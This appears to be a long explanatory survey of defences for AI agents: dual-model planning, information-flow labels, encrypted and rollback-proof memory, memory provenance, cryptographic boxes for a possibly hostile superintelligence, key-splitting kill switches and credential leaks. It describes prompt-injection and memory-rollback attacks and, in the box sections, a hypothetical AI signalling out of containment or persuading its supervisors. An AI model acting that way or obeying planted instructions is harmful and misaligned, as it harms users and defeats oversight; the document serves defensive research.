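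Edoardo Debenedetti and others developed CaMeL at Google DeepMind, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, which trusted software called an interpreter then runs. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The program reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message to the address it returns. The interpreter keeps the address in a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.

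Hostile text in the channel cannot change the control flow, meaning which steps the agent takes and in what order, because the plan already exists. The text can still lead the quarantined model to extract an attacker's address, and the plan would then send Bob's message there. To control the data flow as well, CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. A policy might refuse any recipient address that came from text strangers can edit.

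A plan made in advance is also easy to inspect. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. For a security team, for instance, it can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval. The conversion simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans.

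FIDES comes from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, at Microsoft. Its planner chooses each step as it goes, so the system has to keep track of what the planner has read. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. Combined data takes the stricter label on both counts. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan another, only Bea and Carl may read a text that draws on both:

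{Ann, Bea, Carl} ∩ {Bea, Carl, Dan} = {Bea, Carl}.

The planner's context has a label too, and whatever the planner writes inherits it. After the planner reads a stranger's email, its proposals count as untrusted and the policy can refuse them. To avoid this, FIDES puts data into a variable whenever reading it would make the context's label stricter. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. An answer restricted to yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so the policy can let the planner act on it. For example, the planner can learn that one of three emails requests a meeting, have the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, and create the calendar event without reading any of the emails.

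FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. The agent cannot copy a secret to someone who may not read it, but an attacker who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret from its choices. A stronger property, noninterference, would require that nothing an outsider can observe depends on a secret. Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would prevent the agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading confidential data. In their tests, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The results therefore measure resistance to injection and provide little evidence of how well FIDES keeps secrets from the planner.

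### What hiding data costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, no attack succeeded against any planner whose actions FIDES checked against its policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
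| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data restored much of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the overall loss from the 2025 designs, including CaMeL, at up to 30%. Several of them had worked on FIDES, and they argue that such comparisons are unfair because an unprotected agent in a real product would have to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and a new planner called Prudentia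 59.1%. Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that they allow.

This argument is convincing only if people review an unprotected agent's actions. Kolluri and colleagues assume a reviewer who stops every attack, but real reviewers tire and approve most of what they see. If a company would let its agent run unsupervised anyway, the tasks lost to the protection are a real disadvantage.

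Other results from 2026 are less favourable. Ma and Schmid ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Writing a complete program in advance is demanding for such a small, old model, so a current one would probably do better. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that also plans first. Adding information-flow checks reduced its task success from 53.0% to 29.0% and its attack success rate from 0.4% to zero. The checks had little left to stop because planning in advance had already blocked nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, though they might matter more against attackers who adapt. Despite these drawbacks, Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework for developers.

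### Hiding values from a remote model and restoring them

Many companies run their tools locally but rent the language model from an outside provider. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes local software that tries to hide private values from the provider by replacing them with references, such as h7 for a patient's identifier, before each request to the model. If the model then calls a tool to look up patient h7, the software restores the real identifier just before the tool runs. It also replaces private values in the tool's result before sending the result to the model.

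Both later steps proved necessary. In a test where agents used a DeepSeek model to query a hospital records database, task success was 84.2% with restoration and 4.8% without it. In a shopping test with ordinary masking of the initial data, protected values were still exposed in up to 22.7% of trials, because search results returned them unmasked.

Li and colleagues also compared replacing whole fields with replacing only the sensitive words. On the hospital records, whole-field replacement lowered task success from 84.2% to 52.3% because it removed the parts of earlier queries that showed the model how to write a new one. Replacing only the sensitive words risks leaks because a local model has to find them. On the shopping test, this method leaked protected values in 7.1% of trials with one provider and 12.0% with another, compared with 0.7% for whole-field replacement. The audit looked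 for exact or nearly exact copies of the protected values, so it would not have caught a provider inferring them from the surrounding text. The references also reveal when two entries concern the same patient.

### Tasks that need the content itself

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a forty-page supplier contract and send the summary to a colleague. A reference ID would let the agent forward the contract but not summarise it. SecureClaw's rule-based summary would not help much, because the first 512 characters of a contract usually contain the parties' names and little about the terms.

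A model other than the planner has to read the contract. In FIDES, a quarantined model can write the summary into a variable, which the planner sends without reading. Odersky and colleagues use a similar arrangement for classified files. A separate, trusted model reads the text, and the cloud-hosted model that runs the agent never receives it. The trusted model's answer stays classified, so the agent sees only a placeholder, while the user can read the answer on their own screen. With either design, the company still has to trust whoever runs the model that reads the contract.

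The supplier wrote the contract and might have hidden instructions in it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that injected text could make the quarantined model return, for example, an empty summary. Injected text can also influence how the model uses other material in the same query. If the query includes the company's confidential price limits for comparison, those limits could end up in the summary. FIDES would label that summary as readable only by people allowed to read both documents, so a policy could stop the agent from sending it to the supplier. The label would not prevent the colleague from receiving a false summary.

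Tasks become harder when the contract determines what the agent should do next. "Cancel it if it renews automatically" requires only a yes or no, which FIDES can provide, but "Do everything the contract requires of us this month" requires the planner to know the obligations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the dual LLM pattern has no solution for tasks where the untrusted data specifies the actions. In more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the planner must learn something from the data before it can choose its steps, though sometimes a yes or no is enough. In many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocked the resulting actions as intended.

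Prudentia lets the user endorse a text, which means declaring it trustworthy. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but the user also vouches for any instruction in the email that they overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting the user declassify a whole secret document at once, but decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Prudentia instead asks the user to approve each action that would disclose a secret.

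## Encrypted and signed storage for an agent's memory

An agent's notes from earlier runs can determine where the next invoice goes, so a company has reason to protect them as carefully as the invoices. Encryption protects the notes only from adversaries who lack the key, so whether it helps depends on which adversaries the company wants to keep out.

Whoever operates the storage can copy every file, but encryption stops them from reading the notes as long as the key is kept elsewhere. If they also run the host, the machine the agent runs on, they may be able to read the notes from the host's working memory after the agent decrypts them.

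An outsider who breaks into the storage may care more about changing a note than reading it, for instance to replace an approver's address, and keeping the notes secret does not by itself prevent this.

Containment designs usually distrust the model as well. A model cannot use an encrypted note directly, so with ordinary encrypted storage, a program decrypts the note and puts it in the context, where the model can read it. If a company rents its model from an outside provider, the provider also receives every note that enters the context. Reference IDs avoid this by keeping the text out of the context, and researchers have also tried running models on data that stays encrypted.

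### What authenticated encryption does

Authenticated encryption hides data and detects changes to it in one operation. It takes a secret key k, a value n that the program uses only once, and a note m, and produces a scrambled record c:

c = Enc(k, n, m), and Dec(k, n, c) = m or an error.

Without the key k, an attacker learns practically nothing about the note except its length, and any change to the record almost certainly makes decryption fail. But as with authentication tags, anyone who can check a record can also forge one, so if the agent isn't trusted, a mediator has to hold the key instead.

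Some attacks work even if nobody steals the key. An attacker with access to the storage can delete a record or replace it with an older copy, which still decrypts because it was genuine when the agent wrote it. The attacker can also draw conclusions from record sizes and access patterns. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of hardware protection for agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn that such patterns can reveal that a sensitive task exists. For example, a storage operator might notice that the agent fetches the same long record whenever a particular supplier sends an invoice.

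Encrypting stored records also does not protect data while it is in use. Forough and colleagues cite the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, which allowed one customer of a shared graphics processor to reconstruct another customer's conversation from data left in the processor's memory.

### Releasing keys only to known software

If a company does not trust the host's operator, it must keep the key somewhere on the host that the operator cannot read. One such place is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated region whose code and data the host's operating system cannot read or alter. Recent Intel and AMD processors can protect an entire virtual machine this way, creating a confidential virtual machine in which an agent can run without major changes.

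Remote attestation gives a key's owner evidence that the receiving machine is running the right software. When the software launches, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing the measurement. The owner releases the key only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected value.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that adds two safeguards to this exchange. The user first sends a new random number that the signed statement must include, so the host cannot present an old statement. The statement also includes a hash of a new public key, so the user can be sure the encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment.

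Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Trusted platform software encrypts each memory entry before writing it to disk and decrypts it when loading it. The agents can only ask to save or load their state. Bodea and colleagues used the automated prover Tamarin to verify the attestation protocol. They proved that if the user's final check succeeds, a genuine Omega instance computed the result and no attacker learned the request or the answer. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and does not cover the memory store.

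Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, though Omega can reuse many of these results. Each turn of the agent's loop took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers without confidential hardware. The prototype did not yet include the processor privilege levels meant to keep agents out of the platform's memory, so that isolation was not tested. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add no more than 0.03% to the running time.

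The same hardware can hide data from the device the agent runs on. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's program, the model and the connected applications into separate confidential virtual machines on a user's own device. The suppliers of these components don't trust each other or the device's operating system, so each checks the attestation of its own virtual machine before sending in its model weights, prompts or code. In tests on a development board, this design added less than 5.15% to the running time compared with ordinary processes. The board had a prototype of the required processor features, because no commercial hardware offered them yet.

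Attestation identifies software but does not show that the software will behave well. As Forough and colleagues explain, an agent running in a trusted execution environment can still leak a secret through its own tool calls after reading a hostile document. Their survey compared seven systems, including Omega, against a list of security goals. Only one directly protected the confidentiality of agent memory, and it is a memory-sharing mechanism for confidential virtual machines, not a complete agent system. None fully ensured that attestation evidence and results were current. They conclude that several of the hardware mechanisms seem mature enough for targeted use, but that no broadly established framework yet combines them into end-to-end protection for agents.

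### Restoring an old record

A rollback replaces current data with an older valid copy. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which an agent can send software patches to either of two review services, and a memory file records which one it may use. Version 1 of the file approves an outside vendor. The company later writes version 2, which bars the vendor from receiving confidential patches and requires the internal service.

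An attacker who controls the host stops the agent, restores the saved state that contains version 1, and lets the agent resume. A user then asks the agent to submit a confidential patch to the currently authorised service. The agent checks its memory and sends the patch to the vendor.

If an attacker replaces an agent's memory file with an earlier version, neither decryption nor a content filter would detect the change, because the earlier version is authentic and contains no hostile text. A signature or checksum stored beside the file does not help either, because the attacker restores the matching old one too. The system lacks freshness, an assurance that a record is the latest one. Evidence of freshness has to be stored where the attacker cannot roll it back.

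Omega gives each memory entry a number from a trusted counter that only goes up. ElephantAgent, the system that Jin and colleagues built, keeps a ledger instead. Let C_t be the agent's memory and tool descriptions after step t. The ledger records a digest of them,

h_t = H(C_t),

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Several copies of the ledger run in trusted execution environments on other machines, and the ledger accepts only the next step number, so nobody can rewrite an earlier entry. Before each user request, a trusted component called the Context Guard computes the digest of the local state and asks the ledger for its latest entry. It sends a new random number with the question, so an attacker cannot replay an old answer. The agent receives its memory only if the step number and the digest both match. With the step numbers simplified, the review case looks like this:

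| Moment | Memory on the host | Latest ledger entry | Decrypts correctly | Digest matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Version 1 | (1, h₁) | Yes | Yes |
| After the update | Version 2 | (2, h₂) | Yes | Yes |
| After the rollback | Version 1 | (2, h₂) | Yes | No |

An update has to change both the ledger and the local files, and a crash could leave them inconsistent. The Context Guard therefore computes the new state without changing anything, saves an encrypted record of the pending update, and commits the new digest to the ledger. It changes the local files only after it has a signed receipt. After a crash, it compares the pending record with the ledger, then finishes the update if the ledger has advanced and discards the update otherwise. This recovery process does not prevent repeated external actions. If the crash comes after a tool has sent an email but before the commit,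 the agent may send the email again.

In the rollback test, an ordinary agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leaked the patch in all ten trials. Of five existing defences, four failed in every trial and the fifth failed in seven. With ElephantAgent, the patch never leaked, and another 140 attempts to attack the mechanism itself failed. The same check detects a tool server that changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. On coding tasks, ElephantAgent added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per task, or 2–7% after adjusting for variation in the model's response time.

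Jin and colleagues prove that the agent receives only the latest legitimate state if the cryptography, the ledger and the hardware work and the agent cannot bypass the Context Guard. ElephantAgent's trusted computing base includes the program around the model, while SecureClaw's does not. The Context Guard alone has about 12,000 lines of code. ElephantAgent therefore protects an honest runtime from a hostile host, which is a different problem from containing a hostile runtime.

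The Context Guard holds the key that encrypts the local records, and the ledger service holds the key that signs receipts. Jin and colleagues loaded both keys locally in their experiments, but they recommend that real deployments release them through attestation. The agent also sent its context to DeepSeek's service, so the model's provider received the memory in readable form. An attacker can still delete the local records. If that happens, ElephantAgent stops, and the user has to approve the state it restarts from.

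### Why a signed memory can contain a planted instruction

A signature shows who signed a note and that nobody has changed it since, but not where the content came from. For example, a supplier's document might falsely state that its invoices now go to a different approver. The agent summarises the document and saves the summary under its own signature. Weeks later, it retrieves the summary without the document. The signature is valid because the agent wrote the summary, even though the claim about the approver is false.

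*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this problem with a system of the same name, which records the ancestry of each memory entry as well as its author. The author, such as the user or the agent, signs the entry with a private key, which the host may hold on the author's behalf. The entry then goes into an append-only log, where even a deletion leaves a record. Each entry also lists the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new entry, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how much each one influenced the new entry.

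Entries have a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is worse. If w(p, c) is the influence of an earlier entry p on a new entry c, and τ is a threshold, then

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

MemLineage gives a new memory entry the least trusted level among the entries that strongly influenced it, so a summary of a supplier's document counts as external. The agent can still read the summary, but MemLineage blocks a sensitive action, such as sending an email, if the justification for the action depends on that summary.

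Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewritings as long as the influence weight at each one exceeds a threshold, τ. However, influence is hard to measure. In one of their simulations, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting. By the fifth it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so the label would be lost if τ were 0.3. Giving full weight to everything in the context avoids this, but also marks many harmless notes as untrusted. If no earlier entry's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted by default. An attacker who can trick the model that scores influence into giving low scores could therefore get a planted instruction stored as trusted.

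In a scripted test of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped only the one that used an unregistered key, while MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixed the agent's behaviour in advance, so the test confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't measure how often the attacks would succeed against a real model. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the planted instruction caused the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Signing and checking took less than a millisecond per operation, but using a second model to score influence adds a model call for each saved note.

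MemLineage assumes an honest host, so its guarantees do not cover rollback. When Jin and colleagues tested a third-party version against rollback, it leaked the patch in all ten trials because every restored entry still had a valid signature.

ElephantAgent has the opposite weakness. An instruction that arrives in an ordinary tool result enters the ledger as a legitimate update, and the digests match from then on. The ledger does help with recovery. Jin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read the recorded history from ten trials with an injected notice and ten clean sessions. It identified the step where the notice entered in all ten trials and raised no false alarms on the clean sessions. ElephantAgent then restored the last clean state in about two seconds. However, recovery discards any legitimate updates made since that state, and it begins only when someone decides to check the history.

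### Confirming a memory before the agent uses it

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep planted instructions from reaching the planner. It applies the dual LLM pattern to memory, so a quarantined model searches everything that came from outside, and the protected planning model receives only an opaque label for what the search finds. To use the content, the protected model has to go through a confirmation gate, which shows a person or a checking model the exact text, its source and the user's original request. The program around the two models enforces this separation without relying on encryption, so there is no decryption key for the protected model to obtain.

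Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems and check them in the proof assistant Lean. By the first, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that somebody confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, in which the user types the same things but the untrusted memory differs:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the complete record of what PerMIT displayed and what the gate decided, and Beh is everything the protected model did. Untrusted memory can therefore influence the protected model only through something recorded in DT. Whether a planted instruction gets through depends on the gate's decision.

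Trojan Hippo is a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction that becomes active in a later session. No attack succeeded when the agent's own model or one of two small models made the gate's decisions. But at most 10% of attacks succeeded even with a gate that accepted everything, so the benchmark was not a demanding test of the gate. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who adapt their text to the checking model. In the main tests, the agents' own models wrongly rejected 9–14% of harmless requests, and the small models wrongly rejected 8–32%.

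A confirmation in PerMIT covers one exact value and one tool, but it does not expire and is not limited to one task. If a user confirms an approver's address for the email tool, the agent can still use that address after the approver has changed jobs. An approval in SecureClaw, by contrast, expires and works only once. PerMIT's theorems assume that nobody alters the stored entries or the labels that record their origin. On a host that an attacker controls, another mechanism, such as authenticated encryption combined with a ledger, would have to protect the entries and labels from alteration.

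## Running the model itself on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A company that rents a language model could use FHE to hide its notes and invoices from the provider, which would return an encrypted answer that only the company could read. Someone could also encrypt the model along with its data and keep the key away from the machine that runs it. This is still hypothetical for anything as large as a modern language model.

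### Adding numbers without seeing them

Suppose a company wants an outside computer to add two invoices, for $12 and $30. In a toy scheme for amounts under $100, the company adds a random secret number from 0 to 99 to each amount and keeps only the last two digits:

```
12 + 57 =  69   ->  69
30 + 88 = 118   ->  18
```

The outside computer receives 69 and 18, adds them and returns 87. The company adds its secret numbers, 57 + 88 = 145, keeps the last two digits, 45, and subtracts them from 87 to get 42. The computer gets no information about either amount, because any amount from 0 to 99 could have become 69 or 18 with the right secret number.

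This toy scheme cannot multiply. The product (12 + 57) × (30 + 88) mixes each amount with the other's secret number, and the company could not untangle them without already knowing the amounts. FHE handles both addition and multiplication, as many times as needed. For single bits, these two operations are the logical operations XOR and AND, which are enough to build any circuit. If Enc encrypts, Dec decrypts, and Eval runs a function f on encrypted input, then

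Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x).

In public-key versions of fully homomorphic encryption, anyone can encrypt data and compute on it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt the result. Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

FHE normally protects data from the computer that processes it. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using it to protect the world from a program. He imagined a program called Hal that is far more intelligent than people and possibly hostile, but able to solve a problem that nobody else can. Even without a screen or a network connection, Hal would run on a computer that gives off heat and radiation, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those. His argument has four steps:

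1. A program is itself data for an interpreter, the software that runs it. In the formula above, f can therefore be an ordinary interpreter, and x can be Hal's code plus everything Hal may read.
2. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently distinguish an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of a harmless program.
3. If Hal could affect its surroundings in a detectable way, anyone who observed the effect could distinguish the two runs. So if the encryption holds and the private key is well isolated, Hal has no such effect.
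4. Hal leaves its answer in encrypted form, and the operators delete Hal. A checker then examines the answer, also in encrypted form, and the operators decrypt one bit, pass or fail. They release a readable result only after a pass.

The third step replaces an open-ended question about physics with a question about cryptography. One commenter suggested that Hal might signal in Morse code by alternating pauses with long calculations. Christiano replied that an encrypted program cannot pause, because the machine's operations cannot depend on what the program is computing. The same restriction makes FHE slow, since the machine cannot take shortcuts that depend on the data.

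Hal can still influence people through the released answer. If a problem has several correct solutions, Hal can choose among them, so the box is safest for problems with only one correct solution.

### Whether the encryption would hold

Commenters objected that nobody has proved such encryption secure. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Gentry's scheme depends on the assumption that no computer can efficiently solve a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Christiano admitted that he did not fully trust this assumption. But he argued that Hal's intelligence makes no difference if the assumption is true, and that the operators have lost only a little time if it is false. The second point holds only if they would have run Hal anyway, because false confidence in the box could lead them to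 run a program they would otherwise have left alone.

Christiano also noted that cryptographers believed Gentry's scheme could resist quantum computers. According to the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a quantum computer could break the scheme in polynomial time if the scheme uses the standard kind of lattice. Most later FHE schemes rely on another lattice problem, learning with errors, and many use a structured version of it for speed.

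On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that attacks some of these structured versions. For lattices built from a fixed number of components, each of size n, its running time is

n^O(log n).

This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that the structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

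The attack is far from practical. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of two current encryption and signature standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised companies that use the standards to do nothing for now. Neither document covers FHE specifically.

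Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and none that works on ordinary computers. The second finding matters for Christiano's box because, as he pointed out, Hal would run on an ordinary computer and so could not carry out a quantum attack from inside. An outsider who copied the encrypted program might still be able to read it with a powerful enough quantum computer.

The main evidence for an unproved cryptographic assumption is that experts have tried for years to break it and failed. AI makes that evidence less reassuring because it can help researchers find new flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. People might want to contain the same kinds of models that are good at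 finding such flaws.

### Bugs, leaks and curious operators

Even sound encryption can fail because of faulty software. Christiano expected this to be a smaller problem than usual because the system around the encryption would be very simple. The machine that runs Hal handles only encrypted data, so leaks from it are not a concern. The computer that handles the private key lacks this protection, and a sufficiently capable AI might recover the key from the radiation that computer emits.

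Software that handles keys has often gone wrong. According to the cr.yp.to blog, the reference software for Kyber, which became one of the current encryption standards, needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks. In 2010, Christiano thought proving an implementation correct was far beyond the available tools, though he expected researchers to manage it before anyone built a program like Hal.

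Another risk is that a curious operator with the private key could decrypt Hal's answer even after a failed check. Christiano hoped to destroy the private key and keep a restricted key that could decrypt only approved outputs, but he had no design for one. He later suggested that indistinguishability obfuscation would suit the box better. It aims to hide how a program works while still letting people run it and read its output, but it would be even slower than FHE.

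### The missing checker

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the checker, not to the encryption. In Christiano's main example, Hal's answer is the code for a second AI, and the checker has to certify that this AI is friendly to people. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would learn to certify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proof methods he had in mind would preserve good intentions while a simple, trusted program improved itself. Certifying a finished AI built by an adversary would require much stronger methods.

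Christiano replied that Hal could supply the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Someone would still have to define friendliness precisely enough for software to check it, and he conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. He thought the weak point was the friendliness test, not the quarantine. Wrongly rejecting a good answer only wastes an opportunity, but accepting a bad one defeats the box, and Hal would be searching for bad answers that pass the test.

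Reliable checkers exist for narrower problems. For example, software can verify a formal mathematical proof or test whether a short program correctly predicts a set of measurements. The box makes more sense for problems like these than for Christiano's original question. He later commented that he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

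### What it would cost

In 2010, Christiano guessed that an ordinary program would run a couple of billion times slower under FHE, even on dedicated hardware. He thought researchers might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* (2024), later retitled *FHE Can't Save Us*, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In its own example, however, the slowdown is a factor of billions, since multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds for ordinary numbers. Forough and colleagues give a lower range of 100 to 10,000 for FHE and related methods, but still consider these methods impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters.

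The two estimates cover different work, since the 2024 post includes training and safety testing as well as use. Applied to a model reply that normally takes two seconds, they would mean:

| Slowdown | Time for one reply |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 33 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 5.6 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 23 days |

An agent needs several replies to send one invoice. A trusted execution environment like Omega's slows an agent far less.

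The 2024 post concedes that specialised chips and better algorithms might reduce the slowdown to a factor of 10 to 100. It argues that companies would still refuse, because they build AI to deploy it, and the box would restrict deployment and multiply their computing bill. Governments could require boxing, but only with more coordination than now exists. This argument is convincing for everyday commercial agents, but less so for a single question whose answer is worth a very long wait, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind.

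The post also warns that if the box worked, whoever held the keys and ran the checker would decide whether and when to release a superintelligent system. According to the post, this concentration of power could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI.

### Splitting the key among several holders

One response is to divide the key so that nobody can use it alone. Suppose the key is the number 7. Its owner picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one person cannot, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. Real schemes use a finite number system, in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require m people out of n, the owner gives n people points on a curve that takes m points to determine.

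The 2024 post suggests giving the shares to representatives of different countries or institutions, who would also run the encrypted computation jointly. It estimates that the joint computation would be at least another 100 times slower.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes that custodians hold the shares and monitor the AI's inputs and outputs. If the AI misbehaves, they destroy enough shares to make the key unusable. If any three of five shares are enough to use the key, they would have to destroy three. Requiring more custodians makes the key harder to steal but the system harder to keep running. One commenter pointed out that a physical off switch with several keyholders would do nearly the same job. One advantage of the proposal over a switch is that a thief who copied the encrypted model could not use it without the key.

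In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), Lysandre Terrisse planned to use a quantum form of FHE that supposedly needed no unproved assumptions, but later found that it leaked information about the program. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) instead splits the program using secure multi-party computation, which researchers developed in the 1980s. Three or more computers each hold one share of every value in the program, and no single share reveals anything, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power.

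To add two secrets, each computer adds its two shares. In Terrisse's example, adding the shares of 1 and 1.5 gives shares of a new line with height 2.5 at x = 0. Multiplication produces a curve instead of a line, so the computers have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line.

Terrisse demonstrated the method on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, which ran only three times slower than normal. This is a poor guide to how fast a real box would run, because the three "computers" were lists in a single program, with no network between them. The method also assumes that every computer follows the rules, and any two of the three could combine their shares to read the program. To prevent accidental leaks between the machines, Terrisse recommends placing them at least a kilometre apart, which would slow their communication.

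### An agent's requests have to leave the box

Christiano's box is for a program that answers a question and is then deleted, but an agent has to act repeatedly. An email service cannot deliver an invoice to an encrypted address, so some component with a key must decrypt each request before the service can carry it out. Hardware protection has a similar limit. Forough and colleagues place outside tools and services beyond the protected boundary.

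Anyone who supervises the agent has to see its decrypted output, so the agent can try to persuade them. A commenter on the kill switch proposal argued that the supervisors are the weakest link, not the encryption, and the proposal's author agreed.

The checker's job also changes from examining one final answer to deciding throughout the day whether individual emails and payments may go ahead. A policy engine behind a narrow tool interface already makes these decisions, and encrypting the model does not make them easier. If hidden text in an invoice misleads the agent about the approver, the agent will make the same wrong request with or without encryption, because FHE does not change the result of the computation.

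## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A program that sends an invoice in a company's name usually attaches a bearer token to its request, and the token works for anyone who holds it. API keys, which many services issue to their customers' programs, usually work the same way.

An agent that can read an access token can also reveal it, for example in an email to a stranger, a web search or a note in memory. Credentials are easier to hide from an agent than most other data because the agent rarely needs to read them. An agent has to read a contract to summarise it, but it can send an email without seeing the token that authorises the request.

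### Keys in prompts, variables and files

Users sometimes paste a key into a chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where copies can end up, including the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the original message does not remove these copies.

Developers often put keys in environment variables or files. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives to a program, and other programs started by that program normally inherit the value. Programs running under the same user account can usually read a key file. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a developer tool called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines and ran AI tools already installed on the machines to search for more.

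GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 unique secrets in public configuration files for MCP. The instructions for MCP servers often recommend putting keys in these files. Ganesan reports that 2,117 of the secrets were still valid.

### Leaks in published agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions and code that gives an agent a new function, such as searching a website. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a marketplace called SkillsMP. They used automated searches of the text and code to pick out 3,156 suspicious skills, then ran these in a sandbox with fake credentials, both normally and with hostile text in the material the skills processed. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that showed signs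 of a leak.

They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. In 83 of the skills the leak was deliberate. The other 437 were careless, and their 1,371 issues had four main causes:

| Cause | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing credentials in logs or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing credentials into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
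| Passing credentials through command lines or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
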